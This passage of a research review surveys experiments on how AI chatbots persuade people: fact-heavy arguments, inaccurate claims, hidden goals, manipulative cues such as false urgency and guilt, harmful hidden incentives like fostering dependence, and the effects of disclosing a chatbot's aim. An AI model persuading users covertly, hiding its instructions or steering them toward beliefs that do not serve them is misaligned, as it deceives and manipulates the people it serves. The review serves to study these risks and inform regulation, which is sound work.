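The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in their later training, which suggests that such training can matter more than making a model ten times bigger. The researchers also trained for persuasion. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much a reply will change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made a small open-source model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

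Personalisation did little, which is surprising given how often people worry about messages tailored to their weaknesses. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear gain from interaction, whereas in the British experiments a fixed 200-word message moved people 6.1 points and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points further. The fixed message still had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

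Instructing the models to give facts was more persuasive than seven other approaches, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Across the eight approaches, those that led the models to make more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. These are associations, because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims.

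In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the role of facts more directly, using chatbots that supported rival candidates in national elections. In the United States in 2024, people who talked with a chatbot for Kamala Harris ended up 2.9 points apart from those who talked with one for Donald Trump, on a 0–100 scale of preference between the two candidates. The gap was about 10 points in Canada and Poland in 2025. These gaps are between groups that heard opposite cases, so each chatbot's own effect was smaller. When the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. Stopping the Polish chatbots from personalising their arguments made no detectable difference.

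The smaller American effect is consistent with the idea that chatbots persuade by giving people information. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, and most Americans already knew a lot about Trump. Lin and colleagues found a larger effect on a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without extreme views on the measure, those who heard the case for voting yes and those who heard the case for voting no ended up 22.7 points apart.

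### More claims, less accuracy

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, assessed 466,769 claims the models made in the British experiments and rated 81% as more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting replies with the reward model also lowered the accuracy of the open-source models, though only by about 2 percentage points.

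David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, suggests in Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* that a speaker who needs many facts eventually runs out of good ones and has to use worse ones. On this explanation, falsehoods would be a by-product of using so many facts, not what persuades people.

One of the British experiments supports him. Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open-source model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. The test was mild, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, though, making more inaccurate claims wasn't associated with greater persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

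The false claims weren't especially persuasive, but they should still concern listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 if they had started out opposed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the two projects, points out that Lin and colleagues' chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-leaning candidates. This happened in every country, even though the chatbots were instructed to stick to the facts. A voter who compared the two cases would have had no obvious way to tell which contained more errors.

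### Chatbots against expert debaters

If chatbots persuade by producing information, someone good at presenting facts should be able to compete with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this with 18,978 typed conversations. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

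The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, but AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. No individual human persuader beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, trailed AI by 5.9 points. In another experiment, canvassers from the firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had raised money for until 2023. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

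Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger than theirs.

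The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

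So the AI showed no talent for persuasion beyond its output. If anything, the slowed-down version had a small advantage, since its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the coached debaters' averaged 4.7. But the experiment doesn't show which part of the restriction mattered, because the AI's messages became shorter, slower and less informative at the same time. Participants also found the restricted AI more human and enjoyed talking to it less. Their ratings fell most on how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, which suggests that the lost information mattered most.

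AI may have no such lead outside typed conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,267 people in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet argued about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. On average it was no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Such advertisements can use pictures, music and a human voice. Typed conversation has none of these, and it suits a language model better than almost any other setting.

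The debater experiments suggest that piling up facts makes both people and chatbots more persuasive, although the AI researcher Jillian Fisher told Science News, for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that it is still unclear why this helps chatbots and not people. People can't produce facts as fast as chatbots, but human persuaders who made more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, they detected no difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

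### Better reasons, or more than a listener can check

The median conversation in these experiments lasted 14 minutes. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in that time makes one every 23 seconds. In each interval the participant has to read the claim, judge whether it is true, work out what it implies and type a reply. Few people would try to look up all 37 claims, and nobody would have time to.

Participants did not spot the false claims by other means either. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The total number of claims also predicted the persuasive effect better than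 the number of accurate claims did.

Yet more claims can make a better case. The researchers list three ways they might persuade people. Each claim might add a little support, so that many justify a larger change of mind than a few. A longer list might also be more likely to include the argument that answers a particular person's doubt. Or people might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. Only the third would be a failure of reasoning, and the data don't distinguish between them.

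The effect sizes don't show whether people weighed the claims they heard. The restricted AI made 12 claims and moved people by about 9.7 points, or 0.8 per claim. The unrestricted AI made 25 more claims and moved people by about 4 points more, or less than 0.2 per extra claim. This could be because people weighed every claim but the later ones mostly repeated or overlapped with the earlier ones, or because people stopped paying attention after the first dozen.

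### Keeping a belief after forgetting the argument

If a chatbot's claims persuade people by giving them reasons, we might expect people who remember the reasons to be more likely to stay persuaded. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested this with 867 Americans. Most talked briefly with GPT-4o about free trade or legalising the sale of kidneys, while a control group only wrote down their own views. A week later, 678 participants rated their attitudes again, and those who had talked with the chatbot tried to write down one argument it had made.

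How accurately people remembered the argument was unrelated to how much their attitudes had changed since before the conversation (correlation −0.01). How vividly they said they remembered the conversation was weakly related to attitude change (correlation 0.12), accounting for less than 2% of the differences between people. People seem able to keep an impression of a conversation after forgetting what was said in it.

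Sheen's study counts against a strong link between remembering an argument and staying persuaded by it, but it doesn't show that people are persuaded without reasons. After a week, attitudes in the chatbot groups had not changed reliably more than in the control group, so there may have been hardly any lasting persuasion for memory to explain. The chatbot's arguments were also unusual, because it told people why their own party supported the policy or why the opposing party was against it. Someone could forget such an argument and still remember which side each party was on. A single written answer is also a rough measure of memory.

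It is also quite normal to forget the reasons for a belief. Someone who once worked through a proof can sensibly go on believing the theorem after forgetting every step, because they remember the conclusion and once checked it. Most of what people know about history or medicine is like this. A belief is about as trustworthy after someone forgets the reasons for it as it was when they formed it.

People who keep a belief but forget the evidence for it lose the ability to correct it. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to support kidney sales by citing a study, and a newspaper later reports that the study was a fraud. He can change his mind back if he remembers that the study persuaded him, but if he has forgotten, he may read the report and go on supporting kidney sales. He also can't explain his view to a friend who disagrees, so the friend can't find the flaw in it. Costello and colleagues'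 corrections worked on people who had heard the false claims minutes before and had each one pointed out to them. Nobody has shown that they would work as well on people who had kept the belief but forgotten the evidence.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that talking with a chatbot made people less likely to believe false claims but didn't leave them better at judging such claims for themselves.

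Much of the change in people's views fades as well. About a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' American experiment remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the British experiments lasted that long. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the debater and canvasser experiments again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Psychologists generally expect attitudes to fade faster if people adopted them without much thought. On that view, if AI's many claims had stopped people thinking, its effect should have faded faster than the debaters', and there is no sign that it did. But so little of either effect remained that the comparison is weak evidence.

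### Sensible trust or a substitute for scrutiny

One explanation of these results is that listeners respond sensibly to evidence they can't verify. Chatbots are right most of the time, so it is reasonable to give some weight to what they say, and more weight to ten relevant facts than to two. People usually can't tell when a statistic is invented, and those who believe it are no more foolish than a juror who believes a well-prepared liar. This would explain why the effect collapses when researchers ban facts, why chatbots promote conspiracy theories less effectively when they have to be accurate, and why people readily back down when they learn that the evidence was false.

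The other explanation is that people faced with more claims than they can assess stop assessing them and go by the general impression that there is a lot to be said for that side. This fits the findings that the AI lost its lead when it had to slow down and that the total number of claims predicts persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. It would also explain why people feel well informed after a stream of falsehoods.

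Almost every result fits both explanations. People who trust a chatbot sensibly and people who have given up checking will both accept an invented fact, and both will change their minds less if the chatbot offers no facts. Sensible trust explains the results for accurate promotion slightly better, because a chatbot limited to true facts could still have produced a long list of them. But Costello and colleagues varied how true the claims were, not how well they supported the conclusion, which a listener can still judge without a search engine.

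People sometimes change their minds without being given arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when AI models gave people only bare hints, people were as likely to move from a true claim to a false one as the reverse. This is expected, since a hint contains nothing to evaluate. But some of the movement in any of these experiments may be deference to the chatbot, which would look the same whether its arguments were good or bad.

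Political attitudes can't be checked against correct answers, so *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the changes in opinion that six models produce on policy questions with the changes in earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public discussed the same proposals. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as that discussion did, that is some reason to think it has informed them. But people can reach a well-informed person's opinion by bad reasoning, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that they had weighed any reasons.

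To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the quality and number of claims independently. All the claims should be true, so that nobody needs to look anything up. Half the participants would get claims that strongly support the conclusion. The rest would get claims that anyone who stopped to think could recognize as irrelevant, such as a town's population offered as evidence that a traffic charge would clean its air. Within each half, some people would get five claims and others forty, and some would read them at their own pace while others got them at a chatbot's usual pace. Independent judges with plenty of time would rate the claims beforehand.

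If listeners weigh what they hear, forty irrelevant facts should persuade them hardly more than five, while forty good ones should persuade them much more. If they respond to the number of facts instead of scrutinizing them, the gap between irrelevant and good facts should shrink as the list grows, and shrink faster when people have no time to think. The best setting would probably be a quiz with known answers, like the one in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), in which persuaders steered people towards right or wrong answers and the people answering earned money for being right. The money would give participants a motive to think as hard as they could, so a lack of interest would not explain why forty irrelevant facts still persuaded some of them.

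## Experiments that hide or disclose what the chatbot is trying to do

Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive instructions told the chatbot to persuade people with facts without telling them that this was its goal. Habermas would have called this concealed strategic action. It also withholds information that a careful listener needs. The resident in the traffic-charge example should be far less confident once she knows how the chatbot chose its five facts. So if people change their minds less once they know a chatbot's aim, they aren't necessarily being stubborn.

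People seem to be poor at working out a chatbot's aim for themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose a book to receive from a large catalogue, a random fifth of which was secretly designated as sponsored. People who used an ordinary search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, little more than the 20% expected by chance. People who used a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books chose one 61.2% of the time. Most people didn't notice the steering, and when the researchers told the model to conceal its intent, fewer than 10% detected it.

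### Hidden goals, with and without manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues hid the chatbot's goal from all participants and varied its technique. They ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two fictitious health supplements. They gave their view on a 0–100 scale before and after learning more about the topic.

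One group learned about it from a chatbot that had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and was told not to invent information or deceive. A second group's chatbot also had a covert goal but was told to use eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, pressure to conform and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. The control group had no chatbot and instead turned over cards whose arguments favoured one option. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison shows what a chatbot adds to one-sided text, not its whole effect.

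The table covers people who started out on the opposite side from the chatbot or the cards, and gives the share who switched sides.

| Topic | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot with a hidden goal and manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and finance, both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did, and the differences between the two chatbots could easily be due to chance. But the cue instructions helped in finance when the chatbot argued for the fund a person already preferred. With the cues, 49% of these people strengthened their preference considerably, compared with 42% without them.

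The researchers also gave people chances to act on their views. On policy, 34% of the card group signed a petition in line with what they had been reading, compared with 39% and 40% of the chatbot groups. Donations hardly differed between the groups. In finance, 52% of the card group staked bonus money on their chosen investment strategy, compared with 60% and 62% of the chatbot groups. The chatbots made no detectable difference to what people did about the supplements. Indian participants were more likely than those from other countries to commit themselves or their money on policy and health, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

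Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to check how often Gemini's replies in the policy conversations contained the cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't, yet the two chatbots did about equally well on every policy outcome. People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

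The health results fit less well, because the chatbot with cue instructions did clearly better there than the one without. But the researchers didn't count cues in the health conversations. They also mention a ban on deception only for the chatbot without cue instructions, so the other may have done better by making up claims rather than by applying emotional pressure.

### What this means for definitions based on technique

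These results are compatible with a definition of manipulation based on technique. If manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, as El-Sayed and colleagues hold, then a guilt trip that changes nobody's mind is still manipulation. But the results do suggest that a list of techniques is a poor way to predict which chatbots will change minds. When Gemini had a hidden goal but no cue instructions, about 91% of its replies on policy contained none of the eight cues, and it still outperformed the cards.

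The list also leaves out selecting facts to favour one side, which El-Sayed and colleagues include among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion. A developer who tested the resident's chatbot by counting the eight cues would find nothing wrong with its five true facts. The cues are also hard to count, because the model used to detect them was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on examples the researchers had chosen for their difficulty.

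An account based on hidden influence fits the policy results more easily, because both chatbots hid their goals and were about equally effective. Participants apparently didn't see through either one. They rated the chatbot without cue instructions 3.7 out of 5 on average for giving a balanced and objective perspective on the policy, and the one with them 3.5. But nobody talked with a chatbot that was open about its goal, so the study can't show how much of the effect depended on hiding it.

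### Everyday advice with a hidden incentive

People have less reason to expect an agenda when they ask for help with a career or a relationship than when they discuss a disputed policy. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice with 1,035 American and British adults, using their PUPPET classification of manipulation. Participants picked an everyday question, rated a related statement from 0 to 100, and discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns.

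Some versions of GPT-4o had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user emotionally dependent on the chatbot, extracting personal details or steering the user towards sponsored products. Others had a prosocial one, such as encouraging the user to seek support from real people or to look at cheaper options. Both kinds drew on the same list of manipulative tactics. A third kind had no incentive and no tactics. Half the chatbots of each kind had information about the participant's background and personality.

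Chatbots with harmful incentives moved beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction. Those with prosocial incentives moved beliefs 0.4 points the wrong way with the personal information and 2.8 points the wrong way without it. Neither shift is distinguishable from no change. As in the political experiments, personalisation made no detectable difference. The tactics alone can't explain the contrast between the harmful and prosocial chatbots, since both used them.

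Shen and colleagues suggest that people moved further towards the harmful beliefs because they had more room to do so. Many initially resisted those beliefs, while they often held the prosocial ones already. If someone rates the value of rest at 90 out of 100, that rating can rise by only 10 points, however good the advice. Testing this explanation would require harmful and prosocial statements that people rated equally at the start. Until someone does that, the finding is best read as showing that a chatbot can move people towards beliefs that don't serve them, not that harmful aims make it more persuasive.

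Shen and colleagues then tried to predict the changes from the transcripts. The results of existing methods for detecting manipulation in text correlated poorly with how far beliefs had moved, much as the count of cues did in the Gemini study. Asking four language models directly for each person's final rating worked better. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, so they accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation between people.

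The researchers say that the models systematically underestimated the change, but their detailed results are mixed. Beliefs rose by 3.3 points on average. GPT-4o predicted a rise of 2.0 points, DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost exactly right at 3.2, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 overestimated at 5.5 and 6.1. A company using such predictions to check whether its chatbot was steering people would therefore get a different answer depending on the model it used.

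### Disclosing the aim

Researchers have to keep the chatbot the same and change only what people know about it to measure the effect of hiding its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 1,500 British adults in late July 2026. Each person discussed one of 60 policies, which the researchers chose because Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had found people relatively easy to persuade on them. The chatbot argued for a set position, using the instructions that had been most effective in those experiments.

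The control group saw a plain chat window. The second group first saw a card with the European Commission's badge for AI-generated content and a statement that they would be talking to a chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the conversation. The third group's card added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to admit it. The card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the instructions and warned that the chatbot would use facts, evidence and expert opinion. The server that ran the chatbot had no information about which card a person had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to it.

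| What people saw | People | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | 12.6 |
| A label saying it was an AI | 494 | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus its aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

After adjusting for people's starting attitudes, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the effect of the AI label at less than a tenth of a point, and their data are hard to reconcile with an effect of much more than 2 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they didn't learn anything from it, since 98–99% of every group, including the one without a label, said afterwards that they had been talking with an AI. Nearly 30% of the control group even falsely remembered seeing a label. Boissin and colleagues had likewise found that belief fell about as much whether people thought they were talking with an AI or an expert.

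Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the shift roughly in half. The adjusted reduction was 6.8 points, with a plausible range of about 4 to 9, and the estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies. This is a large effect given that people had to look at the disclosure card for only ten seconds and about a fifth of them couldn't correctly recall it afterwards.

A theory from consumer research may explain the difference between the two cards. According to the theory, people who recognise an attempt at persuasion treat the message as a tactic and examine it more critically. Their awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and how, is called "persuasion knowledge". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the third group scored 0.7 points higher than the second on a seven-point scale of persuasion knowledge, while the AI label alone did not raise the score.

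People's behavior in the conversation also fits the theory. Those who knew the chatbot's aim reported looking for flaws and arguing back in their heads more than the others did, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with about 7% in the other groups. They weren't noticeably angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group. So they seem to have resisted by challenging the chatbot more, rather than by withdrawing from the conversation. But the researchers measured arguing back after measuring attitudes, so they can't show that it caused the smaller shift.

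Even the control group had some reason to suspect that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The researchers framed every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and the control group averaged about 4.6 out of 7 on the persuasion-knowledge scale. The experiment therefore compares people who had a vague suspicion with people who were told plainly. Disclosure might have reduced the chatbot's influence more if it had otherwise passed for a neutral assistant.

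### Are the remaining 6.3 points due to reasons?

We can't safely conclude from the table that reasons produced the 6.3 points of change left after disclosure and that the rest depended on concealment, partly because everyone in the experiment talked to the chatbot. Without a group that discussed something else, we can't tell how much ratings would have moved anyway, or how many people raised their second rating slightly because a researcher was evidently interested in it.

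The points that disappeared may also have had good reasons behind them. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims as accurate, a far higher share than for older models under similar instructions. A listener who knows that a speaker is partisan should, like the resident, allow for what the speaker has left out, but she can easily overcorrect. If she dismisses a sound study because a campaign's chatbot cited it, the warning has made her less sensitive to reasons.

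The shift that remained after disclosure may not be due to reasons either. People who know a chatbot is trying to persuade them can still be swayed by its fluency, and they may not have time to check a long list of claims. Some people also missed the disclosure. From the recall figures, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among people who noticed it, which would leave them with a change of only 4 or 5 points.

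The disclosure also combined information about the chatbot's aim, its methods and its instructions to hide both from users. Those instructions are evidence of dishonesty, and users may have reacted to that more than to the aim. An honest campaign could state its aim without having any such instructions to disclose.

### When a good case meets a warning

Other experiments give some idea of how disclosure affects better and worse cases of persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, conspiracy believers changed their minds nearly as much when they knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about a misconception they held about economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28%, which helped preserve their misconceptions.

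Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested disclosure with a chatbot that gave harmful advice. They adapted it from the PUPPET study, ran it on one of Google's Gemini models and had 488 Americans ask it for advice. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot might be manipulating them. From then on, DISARM tagged suspect replies, which people could open to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve. Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal with DISARM and 15.3 points without it.

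Some of the change in both groups was probably regression to the mean, because the researchers steered people towards topics on which they had given low ratings. The chatbot's actual effect on people who used DISARM may therefore have been close to zero.

| What the chatbot argued | What people learned about it | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories are false (Costello and colleagues) | It would try to change their minds | 83% |
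| An economic belief is mistaken (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*) | It was biased against their party | 72% |
| One side of a policy question, mostly with accurate facts (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Its aim, method and instructions | 50% |
| Harmful advice (Smith and colleagues) | Its tactics and hidden aim, reply by reply | 22% |

Strong arguments appear to keep more of their persuasive effect than weak ones when people are told what the chatbot is trying to do. This would make sense if people who know a speaker's aim rely more on the merits of the argument. But the disclosures also became more detailed and insistent from the first experiment to the last, which could produce the same pattern by itself. The experiments also used different models, beliefs and participants. Separating these explanations would require giving the same disclosure to people who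 hear strong arguments and people who hear weak ones. If disclosure makes people more discerning, it should reduce the effect of weak arguments much more than that of strong ones.

In the DISARM transcripts, people who knew that a chatbot was steering them disputed what it said in 28% of their messages, but challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. This suggests that most people, if they act on a warning about motive at all, respond by examining what the chatbot says. In about 40% of messages they didn't resist at all, and people who resisted less often tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal. This doesn't show that arguing back protected anyone, because people who already disagreed with the chatbot would also have argued more.

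### What European law covers

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, it requires companies that provide chatbots to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Their experiment, which ended two days before the rule took effect, suggests that the rule will have little effect on persuasion in chat windows, where nearly everyone already knows this. The rule may still matter where people can't tell, such as in a social media feed, but the experiment didn't test that. The rule doesn't cover the information that made a difference in the experiment, namely what the chatbot is trying to do and what it has been instructed to say and hide.

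Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". That leaves out manipulation that fails or does little damage, even though the process itself may wrong the person. It also makes small effects hard to deal with, because a shift of a few points may not significantly harm any one voter but could matter a good deal across an electorate. Researchers can't easily test where the threshold lies, because no ethics board would let them cause significant harm to measure it.

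A chatbot could therefore carry a clear AI label, hide its instructions to persuade, and move people by 13 points with carefully chosen true statements. The second group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment talked with a chatbot much like this. Such a chatbot would satisfy the requirement in Article 50 and seems unlikely to cause the significant harm that would bring it under Article 5, though other laws might apply.

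Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsors and explain how they use any personal data to target people. The regulation doesn't currently cover chatbots, and a similar rule for them would have to specify what to disclose. In the book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, although it pointed to a commercial interest. This may be because people could learn from the label that a book was sponsored, but not that the chatbot was trying to make them choose it.

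The rule would be harder to enforce than to write. DISARM could label the chatbot's tactics because the researchers had the chatbot plan each reply and passed the plan to the interface. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an automated classifier's labels hardly matched theirs. Outsiders would therefore have to rely largely on what operators reported about their own chatbots, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

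Operators would have a motive to report as little as possible. People who learned the chatbot's aim and instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, even though nearly all the chatbot's claims were accurate. A health service that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might meet the same disapproval, while a dishonest campaign that disclosed nothing would keep its full effect until someone caught it. All these experiments measured the effect of a disclosure within a single sitting, so they can't show whether people would still read the notice once it was as familiar as a cookie banner.

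## Experiments and surveys on the feeling of being understood

A chatbot can seem to understand its user whether or not she knows its aim. It restates her worry, asks a sensible question and writes that it sees her point. Such signs are usually good evidence that a human listener has understood. With a chatbot, the strength of this evidence depends on how much the model has inferred about the user. One group of researchers has tried to measure this inference with a persuasion game.

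### Persuading without working out what someone thinks

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, had people and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 try to persuade a target to prefer one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine resulting facts, while the target is missing four. At first the target prefers, say, proposal C, and with all the facts it would prefer B. The persuader wants A, and can win only through selective honesty, by disclosing two particular facts and withholding two others.

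Which facts the persuader should disclose depends on what the target already knows and values. In some games the persuader could see this information. In the others, the persuader had to ask for it and work out how each disclosure would change the target's choice. Moore and colleagues treat success in these harder games as a sign of "planning theory of mind". Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's actions in terms of their beliefs and desires, and planning theory of mind is the ability to use that understanding to decide how to change someone's mind.

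The target in the first experiment was a computer program that always chose the proposal that suited it best, given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and rhetoric had no effect on it. A persuader who disclosed facts at random would succeed at most 7.5% of the time. That maximum comes from making six random draws from the nine facts, with repeats allowed. The chance of avoiding both harmful facts is then (7/9)⁶, or about 22%, and the chance of having drawn both helpful facts, if the harmful ones were avoided, is about 34%.

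In the other two experiments, the target was a person instead of the program. In the second, the researchers gave targets a set of values to act on and paid them for choosing the proposal that served those values best. In the third, targets followed their own preferences. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Could the persuader see what the target knew and valued? | o3 | Human persuaders |
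|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Yes | 65% | 22% |
| Rational program | No | 6% | 29% |
| People playing a role | Yes | 66% | 35% |
| People playing a role | No | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own preferences | Yes | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | No | 43% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 did very well when it was given the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance when it had to find them out. It could work out which facts would persuade the target, but it didn't collect the information it needed to do this. In the harder games, it asked an average of 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts, while human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts.

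Yet o3 persuaded about half the role-players without seeing what they knew or wanted, and it asked them less than one question every two games. It was no longer behind human persuaders, though its lead over them in these games, and in the matching games of the third experiment, could be due to chance. Moore and colleagues also checked what the rational program would have chosen if it had heard the same disclosures as the role-players. In the games where o3 couldn't see what the target knew or wanted, the program would have made the choice o3 wanted only 2% of the time. So o3 must have persuaded most of these people by some means other than planned disclosure. This is the main reason the researchers conclude that a model can persuade without planning around another person's mind.

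They suggest several ways it might have done so. People often volunteered what they wanted, so o3 didn't have to ask. When two proposals looked equally good, the program always stuck to its first choice, whereas a person might go along with the persuader. In the third experiment, persuaders could also try to change what people cared about.

None of this implies that o3 tricked people. The role-players' choices always served their assigned values at least as well as the program's choice would have, and in 19% of games served them better. Human persuaders also hardly used the planning ability when they faced other people, though they seem to have it. Their disclosures to role-players would have convinced the program only 2% of the time.

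The evidence has some weak points. Moore and colleagues had to discard more than half the games in the second and third experiments, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the target's values, and the 94% in the table rests on 18 games. They also acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the program because it was poor at planning over several steps, or because it was used to more forthcoming partners. They tested a version from April 2025, and a newer model might ask better questions.

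The conclusion fits findings from freer conversations. Personal information about the listener added little to chatbots' political persuasiveness, and Hackenburg and colleagues traced AI's lead over expert debaters to the amount of information it could supply. In an experiment described in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. GPT-4 showed more signs of understanding, agreeing with people more often and using more pleasantries, but the human persuaders were better at asking questions to learn about the other person.

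### Treating a proposal as an agreement

Clark and Brennan's account of grounding, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other, offers another way to compare apparent with actual understanding. In one of their examples, Barbara performs a grounding act by asking "have a car?" to check that she heard a question correctly. In 2024, Shaikh and colleagues found that language models performed far fewer of these acts than people and tended to assume common ground instead of establishing it.

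Chatbots now ask more questions, and many can remember earlier conversations. A chatbot with memory can fail in a different way, by losing track of what the user agreed to. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, give the example of an AI assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches for the user. In one version she accepts, and in another she changes the subject without answering. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask her in the second.

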